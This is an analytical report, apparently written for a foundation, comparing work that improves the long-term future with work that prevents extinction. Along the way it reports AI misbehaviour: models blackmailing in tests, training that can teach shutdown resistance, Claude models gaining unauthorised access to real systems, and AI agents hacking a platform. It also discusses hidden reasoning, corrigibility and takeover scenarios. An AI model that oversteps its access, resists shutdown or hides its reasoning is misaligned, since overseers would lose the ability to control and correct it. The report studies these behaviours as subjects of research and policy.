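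Showing the model good behaviour did little by itself, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons helped much more. The advice examples were the most efficient, although only the user faced a dilemma and the AI had nothing to gain. They also gave the best results in a broader audit. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the rate rose to 19%.

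They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI. The stories weren't written to deal with blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, the documents' benefits lasted through further training by trial and error. That training was also meant to make the model harmless, so the test doesn't show whether the benefits would survive training for other goals.

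*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that explaining the reason for a behaviour also helped much smaller models carry it over to new situations. One of the three behaviours tested was resisting shutdown, so the technique might instil bad character as well as good.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of AI models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Security tests in 2026 provided practical evidence of this when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning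 and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over from one kind of dilemma to another in older models, while Lindsey describes how such efforts often turn out. The foundation should give more weight to Lindsey's statement, because an AI adviser could improve the long run only if its good character held up in untested situations. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which will make it harder to tell whether a model acts for the reasons it gives.

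The tests also set a low bar, since an adviser that never blackmails anyone could still give poor advice about how to divide up space. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) compared what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection with what an average person would want. He found it a close call but would probably pick Claude. This is one expert's hunch, and he remains very worried about future models. The values researcher could make real progress this year by designing a test of moral advice that people with very different values accept as fair.

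Value-alignment can conflict with corrigibility, because an AI with firm values might resist correction when those values are wrong. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that might ease this conflict by training a model to reason about whatever principles people give it, including ones it has never seen. People could then replace a bad constitution without retraining the model, but a would-be dictator could also give it a constitution of their own.

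### The legal status of digital beings

MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, since they can multiply much faster than people and live in many more places. Humans might own these beings, or the beings might have all the rights humans have, including the vote. If a country with 100 million voters gave the vote to a billion copies of an AI system, the copies would have 91% of the votes. MacAskill admits he doesn't know what a good society of humans and digital beings would look like.

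The values researcher can take small steps in the meantime. Anthropic has created a role that focuses on AI welfare, and he could urge other companies to do the same. He could also try to persuade a government to include even a vague commitment to digital welfare in its policy, or start a public discussion of economic and political rights. Only legislatures can grant those rights, although companies can improve welfare on their own. If a second large company made a real sacrifice for its models' welfare, that would be a better sign than any number of vague commitments.

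These steps could matter in the long run because early arrangements may last. People who profit from owning AI systems will be reluctant to stop, and AI-enforced laws might make ownership permanent. We can't count on the systems to object, because MacAskill expects companies to train them not to ask for rights.

We could grant digital beings too few rights and exploit vast numbers of them, or grant too many and, as West warned, lose power to them. MacAskill's answer is to make major laws expire unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped bring in countries besides the US, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. But an expiry date works better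 for limits on AI than for rights, because once digital beings had most of the votes, they could renew their own right to vote.

### Rules for space

A treaty banning all claims to other star systems would be hard to negotiate. MacAskill also suggests a much smaller step, which is to add a clause to a law or treaty already being drafted, forbidding anyone to claim resources beyond the solar system without international agreement. Few people care about this yet, so few would object. Little thought has gone into such wording in existing law. The Outer Space Treaty keeps referring to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies in the solar system hold vastly more resources.

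The researcher would spend his first year with experts in space law, who are a fairly small community. The year would be a success if some government agreed to propose a draft clause. He could also work on asteroid mining, where early rules about ownership might set a precedent for other stars. US policy is currently very permissive towards private companies that extract resources in space, so the precedent may not be the one MacAskill wants. A clause could also backfire if only the more responsible countries obeyed it.

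He also suggests agreeing on limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches, say, 1% the size of Earth's. Governments might find this easy to accept now, but it could leave them very little time later. If the space economy doubled every six months while Earth's stayed the same size, it would grow from 1% to 100% in just over three years.

### Better ways of deciding together

Many elections use plurality voting, in which each person votes for one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose A gets 40%, B gets 35% and C gets 25%, and everyone who voted for B or C finds both acceptable but dislikes A. A wins, although 60% of voters dislike A. Under approval voting, people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so B and C would each have got 60%.

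MacAskill thinks better voting methods, or assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, could improve many decisions about the world after AGI. But he knows of no major institution that has made much use of the decades of research on these ideas. The main exception is instant-runoff voting, which experts don't rate highly. The obvious obstacle is that the people who would have to approve new rules usually gained power under the old ones.

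The researcher would probably have more success with institutions that don't exist yet, such as the governing board of an international AI project. He could draft its voting rules this year and use AI to simulate how well they would work. If the founders adopted them, the rules might last for the same reason that bad ones do. But even under good rules, decisions reflect only the wishes of those who can vote. If digital minds had no vote, counting human preferences more accurately could make their exploitation harder to end.

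### AI tools for reasoning

AI tools need the least agreement. The researcher could build one that checks facts, makes forecasts or helps negotiators find a deal, and anyone who liked it could use it. Governments would be slower to adopt it because of privacy concerns, procurement rules and officials who have no time to learn to use it. MacAskill thinks society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much. He also suggests an independent agency to rate how well AI models help users form accurate beliefs.

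This work could have broader benefits than the rest, because better judgement would help with every later decision, including those about space and digital minds. The researcher could also quickly measure part of the benefit by checking whether officials forecast better with the tool than without it. But the work would also help people with bad aims, and an AI that argues well for true claims could probably argue well for false ones.

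MacAskill would also like donors to pay for large amounts of AI research on these big strategic questions as soon as AI is good enough. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, using better methods than experienced human researchers had proposed. It didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. The agents could also measure whether their ideas worked. Strategic research would lack that advantage, because nobody has a benchmark for good advice on questions such as how to divide up the galaxy.

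### Why many people expect little progress

MacAskill and Trammell discuss the obstacles in their supplement for Forethought. One is that few of the solutions are technical fixes that one organisation could apply alone. A foundation can stockpile masks against a pandemic on its own, but it can't give digital beings rights or divide up the stars. Some proposals would also face opposition from people who benefit from the way things are, such as the owners of AI systems.

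Timing is another problem. Questions about distant space may arise only once AI is far more capable, so today's work could prove irrelevant or have unforeseen effects. It could also come too late. AI safety took many years to become a serious field, and superintelligence may arrive before a new field can do the same. MacAskill and Trammell therefore think neglected Flourishing work looks better if AGI is at least three years away. They accept that such doubts often justify a large discount, but argue that even a 90% discount can leave a lot of expected value.

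In the EA Forum's debate of March 2025, many other voters shared Shlegeris's view that Flourishing was much less tractable. Bella favoured preventing extinction mostly for this reason. Mjreard thought that people overrate how well we can predict our effects on the future, and that extinction may be the only thing we can affect with lasting results. Riché asked the doubters whether the obstacle was that we cannot change the values of superintelligent AI or that we do not know which values to give it.

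Tremlett thought both were obstacles. He replied that we don't understand present models well, and that what they write may not reveal their goals. He also knew of no uncontroversial value to give them that wasn't already part of trying to control them. Kutasov and colleagues show that training can change how a model behaves, but this doesn't resolve his doubt about its goals. His second point is harder to answer, though teaching models good moral reasoning rather than fixed values, as MacAskill prefers, would at least reduce the number of values that people have to agree on. Another voter, zdgroff, was more hopeful and suspected that improving the future was not much less tractable than preventing extinction, giving as examples political processes for digital minds and democratic institutions for the age of AI.

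MacAskill and Trammell reply more generally that Flourishing covers many separate problems, which are unlikely to all be intractable. If each of the six areas above had an independent 30% chance of being tractable, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was. But the chances aren't independent, because if we can't predict how our actions will affect the distant future, all six areas are less likely to be tractable.

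They also point out that people can practise on small versions of these problems. We can't yet choose the values of a superintelligence, but companies already choose values for current models, and governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids. AI safety researchers developed their methods in the same way, on the models they had.

The two arguments that move MacAskill and Trammell most are the history of AI safety and the case for building a field early, before the best projects are clear. About a decade ago, almost no organisations worked on AI takeover besides the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MacAskill and Trammell were very sceptical that anyone could make progress. Now there are dozens, partly because early researchers built up the field before it was clear what would work. This history shows that a field can learn to use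 money and talent, but it doesn't show how far AI safety has lowered the risk of takeover. It is also only one success story, and people have mostly forgotten the speculative fields that failed.

### The argument from logarithmic returns

MacAskill and Trammell also argue that tractability varies less between problems than scale or neglectedness does. The argument comes from Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022). Kwa measures tractability by the share of a problem we would expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. If returns are logarithmic, every doubling solves about the same share.

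If the baseline is that each doubling of resources solves 10% of a problem, then for a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling solves only 1%. Solving 10% of it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, and Kwa thinks humanity could usually do better than that with so much money. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved completely by a single doubling, and people rarely neglect problems that easy. Most problems should therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling, a hundredfold range.

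In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns. He imagines a field with many separate problems of very different difficulty. Suppose ten problems take about a month each, ten take about ten months and ten take about a hundred, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. If people start with the easiest, each new batch will take ten times as much work as the last but bring the same benefit. He warns that this pattern can break down early in a field, and most work on Flourishing is at that stage.

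Readers of Kwa's post gave examples of such breakdowns. When Covid appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could deliver a vaccine to billions of people. Another reader had looked into adapting to extreme heat and found no organisation to fund. The first money spent on a new field may therefore achieve very little unless it attracts much more money.

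A more serious weakness is that the argument assumes extra work helps. According to a reader of Kwa's post, Luke Muehlhauser finds almost all the AI governance interventions he looks into as likely to do harm as good. If the same were true of proposals about space or digital rights, and the possible harm were as large as the benefit, doubling the resources would achieve nothing on average. We would have to find out which projects help before more money could do any good.

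Even the bottom of Kwa's range, which assumes that each doubling of effort on Flourishing solves 1% of the problem, is a bold claim. With S at 80% and F at 10%, solving 1% of the problem would do as much good as removing 36% of all existential risk this century. If only a hundred people worked on Flourishing, the assumption would imply that another hundred could do that much good.

### The guess of 10 to 100

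MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on Surviving. They call this their least certain figure and give no calculation for it.

The upper end doesn't fit well with the argument from logarithmic returns. Suppose doubling the work on Surviving would remove 10% of existential risk. If Flourishing is ten times less tractable, doubling the work on it would solve 1% of the problem, which is still within Kwa's range. If it is 100 times less tractable, doubling the work would solve only 0.1%, and solving 10% would take 100 doublings, or about 10³⁰ times the present resources. With a 100-fold difference, both problems could lie within Kwa's range only if doubling the work on Surviving would end all existential risk, which nobody believes.

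Whether Flourishing is 10 or 100 times less tractable than Surviving could also decide which to prioritize. With the 36-to-1 lead in scale from the earlier example, doubling the work on Flourishing would do 3.6 times as much good as doubling the work on Surviving if Flourishing is 10 times less tractable, but only about a third as much if it is 100 times less tractable. With a 12-to-1 lead, it would do 1.2 times as much good in the first case and about an eighth as much in the second. These figures leave out the fact that doubling a small field takes fewer resources than doubling a large one.

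Nobody has evidence for any particular figure, so the foundation would do better to compare specific projects instead of whole problems, as one of Kwa's readers prefers to do. For example, a test for secret loyalties in AI systems and a plan for digital minds' voting rights both count as work on Flourishing. An AI company could use the test within a year, but nobody yet knows what a good plan for voting rights would contain.

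## Measuring which aim is more neglected

In their supplement for Forethought, MacAskill and Trammell make what they call a rough guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on Surviving. They show no count to support it. The figure matters because extra money usually does more in a small field than in a large one. A million dollars would make a $30 million field about 3% bigger, but a $2 billion field only 0.05% bigger.

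Their guess is about "quality-adjusted" money and labour, so a badly spent dollar counts for less than a well-spent one. Nobody can make that adjustment from published figures, but the foundation can at least add up the money and count the people.

### Counting the money and the people

Funding for survival is easier to count than funding for flourishing. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety, and its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The whole field spent about $9 million in 2017, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

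More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. It has also given over $150 million for biosecurity so far in 2026, up from $65 million in 2025. In a hiring notice that spring, Coefficient Giving (2026) had expected to spend only around $1 billion on AI and biosecurity together.

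These totals are rough. Some grants appear twice in the bulletin, because one funder gives through another. The $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, and that programme covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. But the bulletin leaves out whatever AI companies and governments spend on their own safety teams.

Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, about 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The count includes safety teams inside companies and government institutes but misses many academics. It also includes Forethought's staff, who would mostly belong on the flourishing side.

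Nobody seems to publish a total for Flourishing, so the foundation has to build one from parts:

- Forethought planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026 on about 13 staff, or $5.1 million on 16 if it raised enough, according to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). Even some of this is survival work, since one of its topics is whether humans could make deals with AI systems to prevent a takeover.
- A few dozen people at a handful of organisations work on the risk that AI will concentrate power, and even fewer do so full-time, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.
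- Perhaps a few dozen more worked on the main questions about digital minds in 2024. Longview, which advises large donors, has since offered grants typically worth $50,000 to $2 million for such work. Longview's *Request for Proposals* (2026) describes the small number of people in the field as the main bottleneck.
- For AI tools that improve reasoning, there is no good count of either money or people.

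If "a few dozen" means about 40, all this comes to roughly 100 people. Forethought's larger budget is about $320,000 per staff member, and at that rate 100 people would cost $32 million a year. Survival gets about $1.95 billion, counting AI safety and Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants, which is about 61 times as much. The ratio by headcount is only 11 to 1, and headcount may be the better guide because the foundation is hiring a person.

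Both ratios fall within MacAskill and Trammell's range, but they depend heavily on how work that could count toward either aim is classified. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give $100 million in 2026, and the bulletin classes all of it as AI safety, although AI welfare is one of Macroscopic's priorities. Suppose a third of that money is for AI welfare, and that 5% of all AI safety money goes to deciding what values AI should have and 25% to governance. These shares are guesses, but the table uses them to show how the ratios change when each kind of work is counted toward the other aim.

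| Work that counts as Flourishing | Flourishing | Surviving | Ratio of Surviving to Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrow estimate | $32 million | $1,950 million | 61 |
| Also a third of Macroscopic's money | $65 million | $1,917 million | 29 |
| Also work on AI's values | $155 million | $1,827 million | 12 |
| Also AI governance | $605 million | $1,377 million | 2.3 |
| All AI safety work | $1,832 million | $150 million | 0.08 |

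The last row matches the rules of the EA Forum's debate week, which counted most AI safety work as improving surviving futures. Flourishing then gets about 12 times as much money as survival. The headcount is just as sensitive to how work is classified, because moving the 500 people in policy and governance to flourishing would leave 600 on each side. So a funder who quotes the ratio of 61 must also count nearly all AI governance as survival work when assessing scale and tractability.

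A loose definition can also inflate the estimate of flourishing spending even if it excludes AI safety work. *Digital Minds in 2025* (Caviola, Saad and Millership, 2026) includes the Astera Institute's plan to spend more than $600 million over ten years on neuroscience, partly to learn how brains produce conscious experience. That is about $60 million a year, nearly twice the narrow estimate for all flourishing work. Some of this research may eventually help us tell whether an AI system can suffer, but most of it would look much the same if nobody had worried about digital minds. Humanity AI, a group of funders, announced another $18 million for AI that serves the public good (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026), much of it presumably for AI's effects on people now alive.

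### The argument from latent demand

MacAskill and Trammell also expect the gap to grow. Most people badly want to stay alive, so if they came to believe AI or engineered pathogens might kill them, they would demand action. This is latent demand, a desire people have but don't yet act on because they don't see the danger.

The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million. This comes from what people will pay to make small risks smaller. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying values her life, in this sense, at $10 million. Now suppose a policy cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the US by 0.1 percentage points:

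- 340 million people × 0.001 = 340,000 deaths avoided in expectation
- 340,000 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

MacAskill and Trammell, drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, more cautiously estimate that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a fairly small reduction in risk. That is nearly 2,000 times what philanthropists will give to AI safety this year.

The $3.4 trillion sum measures how much people care, not how much they will spend. It comes to $10,000 per person, or $40,000 for a family of four, and few families would vote for a tax that large. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend such amounts. But even a thousandth of the sum would be more than everything in the table.

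No comparable desire motivates most work on Flourishing. Hardly anyone worries about whether people will put distant galaxies to their best use, or whether a misaligned AI that kills us all will go on to do something worthwhile. MacAskill points out that a society could be heading for a serious moral error and not care.

MacAskill and Trammell put one large exception in a footnote. People do care about dictatorship, at least when they can picture living under it. 80,000 Hours thinks almost everyone has an interest in preventing AI from concentrating power, including most of today's powerful people, who might lose out to their rivals. Work against AI-enabled coups could therefore attract a lot of money once people see the threat, just as work on AI takeover could. The argument from latent demand applies much better to space and digital minds than to coups.

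### Do people act on their wish to survive?

When he announced the series for Forethought, MacAskill also wrote that, since people want so much to live, existential risk can be high only if there is some major failure of rationality. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments that such failures are common and happen whenever a problem takes a little foresight. Ageing has killed nearly everyone who survived other causes of death, yet ordinary people spend more time and money on their local sports team than on anti-ageing research.

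MacAskill answered that someone who supports a sports team has different preferences, but most people will pay huge sums to avoid dying in the next ten years and almost never do anything they know has a 5% chance of killing them. Shah asked whether people are then fine with dying in the next hundred years. He mostly agreed that high existential risk would mean many people were failing to pursue their own interests, but he thinks people often do fail at this, and that a group can be irrational even when most of its members are not.

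JackM, another commenter, defended MacAskill on ageing by arguing that death in old age is less bad than death in youth, that people may doubt the research works, and that everyone would benefit from a cure whether or not they had helped pay for it. The last point also supports Shah. Everyone would benefit from safer AI too, so each person has a reason to let others pay for it.

David Mathers, a forecaster, applied the same idea to AI companies. A company that holds back does little for its own safety, because this seldom stops its competitors. Its leaders might think there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will kill them, and that dropping out of the race would lower this only to 9%. Dropping out would then mean giving up the company's future to reduce the risk by one percentage point. They might carry on even if they fully understood the danger and every company would prefer that all of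 them stopped. Mathers added that one leading company with irrational optimism about safety would be enough to keep the race going. Some leaders might also want the rewards of building advanced AI first so badly that they would accept terrible odds.

MacAskill replied to Shah but not to Mathers. His original post allows for deluded leaders and for leaders who would gamble with their lives for more power. It doesn't address the race between companies, which is the more serious problem because the wish to survive may have no effect on what any single company does in a race. A government could change that by binding all the companies at once, so the forecast depends on whether frightened voters and politicians bring about rules or public spending.

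### The forecast in late 2026

By December 2026 politicians were paying much more attention. Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, each with a regulator that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). A week earlier the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026).

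This is roughly what MacAskill and Trammell predicted. MacAskill had also suggested that "warning shots" could release some of the latent demand, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. The timing is consistent with the incident having caused the politicians' interest, but doesn't prove that it did.

So far, though, there is more talk than action. None of the three American proposals is law, and Burnham wants international principles before a British bill. Funding has grown much faster, but it comes from a few rich donors who were already worried, and the wider public hasn't yet paid for much. Coefficient Giving attributes its own expansion mainly to its belief that transformative AI may arrive sooner and to the new philanthropic money it expects in these fields.

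The evidence is mixed on the second half of the forecast, that society would go on ignoring questions about Flourishing. It looks right about governments. Caviola and colleagues report that digital minds were missing from the main American and British AI plans of 2025 and from the statement of that year's AI summit in Paris. Legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington took an interest only to propose bans on legal personhood for AI. A review at MIT found that AI welfare had the least governance coverage of 24 kinds of AI risk.

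Donors have moved further toward funding flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell wrote that Open Philanthropy would not want to fund many of these areas. Since then, Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, seems to have become open to funding work on digital minds, and Macroscopic expects to expand its grants greatly. If the narrow flourishing estimate of $32 million also held for 2025, the funding ratio was about 19 to 1 that year and would have tripled by 2026. But flourishing funding has almost certainly grown too, and nobody has measured how fast.

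### Does almost everyone already work on the future?

Flourishing looks much less neglected if it includes the work of every political movement that tries to improve the future, as one voter in the debate week suggested. Another voter in the discussion thread run by Tremlett thought that even ordinary foreign aid and government reform would count, which would make extinction the niche concern. Derek Shiller replied that few of the people doing this work are planning for a world with human-level AI, though there may be little time to prepare once it arrives.

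Shiller is right that few people have such plans, but the older work could still help. Suppose the world spends $10 billion a year on defending democracy, and each dollar does 1% as much to prevent an AI-enabled coup as a dollar aimed directly at the problem. That spending would be worth $100 million of direct work, three times the narrow estimate for all of Flourishing. Independent courts and a free press probably make a coup harder, even if nobody designed them with AI in mind. MacAskill and Trammell rightly reply that many people worry about autocracy, but very few work on AI-enabled military coups. This is a good reason to measure neglect project by project. For example, many people already work on improving elections in general, but older work gives little help in testing AI systems for secret loyalties.

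Forethought's *Donate* says that people who worry about advanced AI have so far worked mostly on misalignment, partly because early researchers made a strong case for it and nobody had yet done the same for the other problems. Forethought has an interest in this explanation because it is asking for money to fill that gap. But if the explanation is right, the neglect of the other problems is partly a historical accident and is little evidence of how hard they are.

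### When neglect is a warning

A field may also be small because people have good reasons to avoid it. MacAskill and Trammell concede that their main argument for neglect could also be a reason to think the work is less tractable. If people already want to survive and just don't know about the danger, a researcher only has to inform them. But if people don't care about digital minds, she has to change what they value, and those who profit from owning AI systems may oppose her.

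The foundation shouldn't estimate neglectedness and tractability separately and then multiply them as if they were unrelated. Suppose two explanations for Flourishing's neglect are equally likely. If people have merely overlooked it, it is 10 times more neglected than survival and 10 times less tractable. If they actively resist it, it is 100 times more neglected and 100 times less tractable. The product of the two factors is 1 in both cases. But the average neglectedness is 55 and the average tractability is 0.055, and multiplying these averages gives about 3. The foundation would overrate Flourishing about threefold, because the possibility of resistance would raise its estimate of neglectedness proportionally more than it lowered its estimate of tractability.

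The error could also be in the other direction. An almost empty field may still have its easiest projects left, in which case the most neglected work would also be the most tractable. MacAskill and Trammell say that neglect and tractability roughly cancel out. That is a reasonable summary of two very uncertain guesses, but it doesn't help the foundation identify which kind of neglect it is looking at.

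To find out, the foundation can ask what has kept others away from a particular project. Longview's *Digital Sentience Fund* lists about $2.5 million of vetted projects on digital minds that are ready to start and lack only money. A donor can fix that kind of neglect. A campaign for digital minds' voting rights is also neglected, but even with funding it would have to win over legislators whose voters might lose power.

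## Finding where the two aims overlap and conflict

A foundation comparing specific projects will soon find some that serve both aims. A test for secret loyalties, for example, could catch an AI system that serves a would-be dictator, or one with secret goals of its own. Several people in the EA Forum's debate week rejected the forced choice for this reason. In the thread run by Tremlett, Peter Wildeford wrote that the dichotomy is less clear than people think, because killing every human is very hard and much ordinary policy work on global catastrophes deals with many threats besides extinction. Cotton-Barratt thought the question gave little guidance, because a lot of work affects both aims. In *jackva's Quick takes*, another user saw no clear upside in settling the question, since few projects fall predictably on one side.

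They are right about the projects, but the foundation still has to decide which mixed projects are better, and the SF model can help.

### Adding up both effects

If a project changes S by ΔS and F by ΔF, it raises the expected value of the future from S × F to (S + ΔS) × (F + ΔF). Multiplying out, the project adds

F × ΔS + S × ΔF + ΔS × ΔF

The first term is the gain through survival and the second is the gain through flourishing. The third is tiny for anything one researcher could do, and the formula in *Beyond Existential Risk* includes it in the trajectory impact. The table applies this to three invented projects, with S at 80% and F at 10%. All figures are in percentage points.

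| Project | Change in S | Change in F | Gain through survival | Gain through flourishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | +1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mixed | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Safety with a side effect | +1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.16 | −0.06 |

The mixed project does half as much for survival as the pure one but is worth 30% more. The last project does harm, although anyone who looked only at existential risk would rate it as highly as the first.

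That verdict depends on F. If F is above about 16%, the last project does more good than harm, and at 50% it adds 0.34 points. Two funders who agree about a project's effects can therefore disagree about whether to fund it if their estimates of F differ. The side effect is also very hard to measure. At the table's values, a fall in F of 0.12 points would cancel a one-point gain in survival, and nobody can estimate F that precisely. The formula is still useful because it prompts the foundation to consider side effects, even when their size can only be guessed.

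One more term covers futures in which AI takes over. The foundation has chosen to count every takeover as a failure to survive and to add whatever value the AI systems create separately. If failed futures are worth V on average, improving them by ΔV adds (1 − S) × ΔV, and each point of survival is worth F − V instead of F.

### Where one project serves both aims

Alignment research mostly helps by making survival more likely. It may also help people build AI systems that reliably enforce laws, whether good or bad, so it could raise or lower F.

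What we align AI to could affect all three quantities. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that the character of AI systems will influence how well society handles problems such as concentrated power (F), how likely a takeover is (S), and how good the future would be after one (V). For example, MacAskill suggests that an AI that cared somewhat about humanity might seize power without violence, leave people a flourishing society on Earth and take only the resources beyond the solar system. Good values would also matter if a pandemic killed everyone and AI systems carried on our civilisation.

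If S is 80% and every failure is an AI takeover, making takeover futures one point better would add 0.2 points, twice the value of cutting takeover risk by one point. But MacAskill admits in a footnote that if we fail so badly that AI takes over, we have probably also failed to give it decent goals. The method has to work in the worlds where our other methods failed, so the foundation should expect a much smaller ΔV than a test on today's well-behaved models might suggest.

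Preventing human coups mainly raises F, unless the resulting regime would be nearly worthless. If a coup would leave the future worth 2% of the best feasible one instead of 10%, cutting its probability by one point in worlds that survive adds about 0.06 points, nearly two thirds as much as cutting the risk of an AI takeover by one point. In *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, a thread begun in 2024, Cotton-Barratt treats the two dangers as closely related. He describes a race to put a good reflective process in charge of the future before a bad one takes over. Stopping either an AI takeover or a human one helps keep a bad process out.

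Slowing AI development could serve both aims. It would give alignment researchers more time to find mistakes and everyone else more time to decide what to do with the technology. MacAskill thinks even self-interested politicians might want this, because an economy that doubled every six months would be highly destabilising and those now in power have the most to lose. If one country had a clear lead, it could slow down by keeping people involved in AI research, or by not pooling its companies' chips. Pooling would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs.

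Wars and pandemics that humanity survives may matter more for F than for S. MacAskill expects the survivors to be less trusting, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas. He also thinks the world is more democratic than we should expect if history ran again, so democracies destroyed by a war might not come back. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a pandemic that would lower F by half a point and a 0.1% chance of one that would kill everyone, and a programme halves both risks. The programme adds 0.02 points through flourishing and 0.005 through survival. On these invented figures, four fifths of its long-run value comes from preventing milder pandemics, even though such programmes are usually described as protecting us from extinction.

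MacAskill doubts that a moderate disaster would do much good by frightening people into preparing for a worse one. The world is not much better prepared for a pandemic than it was before Covid, and trust in vaccines seems to have fallen.

Better tools for reasoning and coordination also serve both aims. Cotton-Barratt contrasts them with work that mainly improves the future, such as spreading good values or reducing the risk of the very worst outcomes. He thinks work that serves both aims has more leverage even for someone who cares only about the quality of the future, though he gives no figures. MacAskill similarly wants careful and honest people in charge of AI because whoever makes the decisions will affect takeover, bioweapons, digital minds and space all at once. This argument is easy to abuse, since nearly everyone who wants power believes they would use it responsibly.

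### Safety through centralised power

Some of the most effective ways to raise S could lower F. MacAskill fairly presented the case for concentrating power in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. If many groups could each build a misaligned superintelligence or an extremely powerful bioweapon, we might be safer with only one or a few powerful actors. The strong world government that he and Assadi discuss is an extreme version of this.

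He rejects it, partly for the same reasons he expects a global dictatorship to be bad. He also thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral views and would keep them even after reflection.

With S at 80% and F at 10%, a drop of about 0.6 points in F would cancel the benefit of a centralised AI project that raised S by five points. A larger drop would make the future worse overall, even if most of its value remained. Someone who thinks F is 50% would accept a drop of nearly three points.

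MacAskill feels this conflict in his own work. He has designed an international project to build AGI, which some readers on Twitter called dystopian because the US would lead it and it would have to shut out competitors. He told Wiblin that there is "a huge tension" between this and his dislike of concentrated power. He defends the project because he thinks the likely alternative is one run by the US alone, which worries him much more. Any one democracy might become authoritarian during the transition to advanced AI, he argues, but five are unlikely to all do so. Each member would also want the AI's constitution to forbid it from helping another member's leader seize power.

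If each of five democracies had an independent 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be only 0.03%. The chance of at least three doing so would be about 6%, which matters more if the project decides by majority vote. But the chances wouldn't be independent, because all five governments would face the same temptation from the technology. One member might also control most of the chips, leaving the other four with votes but little power. The coalition eases the trade-off only if the smaller members can stop the largest, for instance by controlling factories it needs.

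### Obedient AI in the hands of a few

The two aims conflict similarly over how obedient AI should be. MacAskill describes a spectrum from a hammer, which does whatever its owner wants, to an AI that has its own goals and helps people only if it feels like it or they pay it.

The best argument for obedience is that people can stop and correct an obedient system. In the comments on *AI character is a big deal*, the LessWrong version of the paper on AI character, MacAskill and Davidson's side accepts in reply to a critic that aiming for corrigibility may make takeover less likely. But wholly obedient AI systems would also make coups much easier, which is the best argument against obedience.

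MacAskill wants a compromise in which AI systems have broad, uncontroversial "prosocial drives" but don't promote a particular moral view. Wiblin objected that many people find it creepy for an AI to weigh their requests against a plan to improve them as people, especially if they don't share its makers' philosophy. The compromise also leaves some of the risk, since even a mild drive can turn out differently from what the developers intended.

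Another of MacAskill's proposals could make it safer to give AI values of its own. Developers would train AI systems to be risk-averse, so that they prefer a modest guaranteed reward to a gamble on a huge one. He thinks rebellions are rare in rich democracies partly because people there have a lot to lose. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth $1 quadrillion. If it values every dollar equally, we would have to offer it $500 trillion not to try. If it values each doubling of its wealth equally, and would be left with $1 million after a failed attempt, it would accept about $32 billion.

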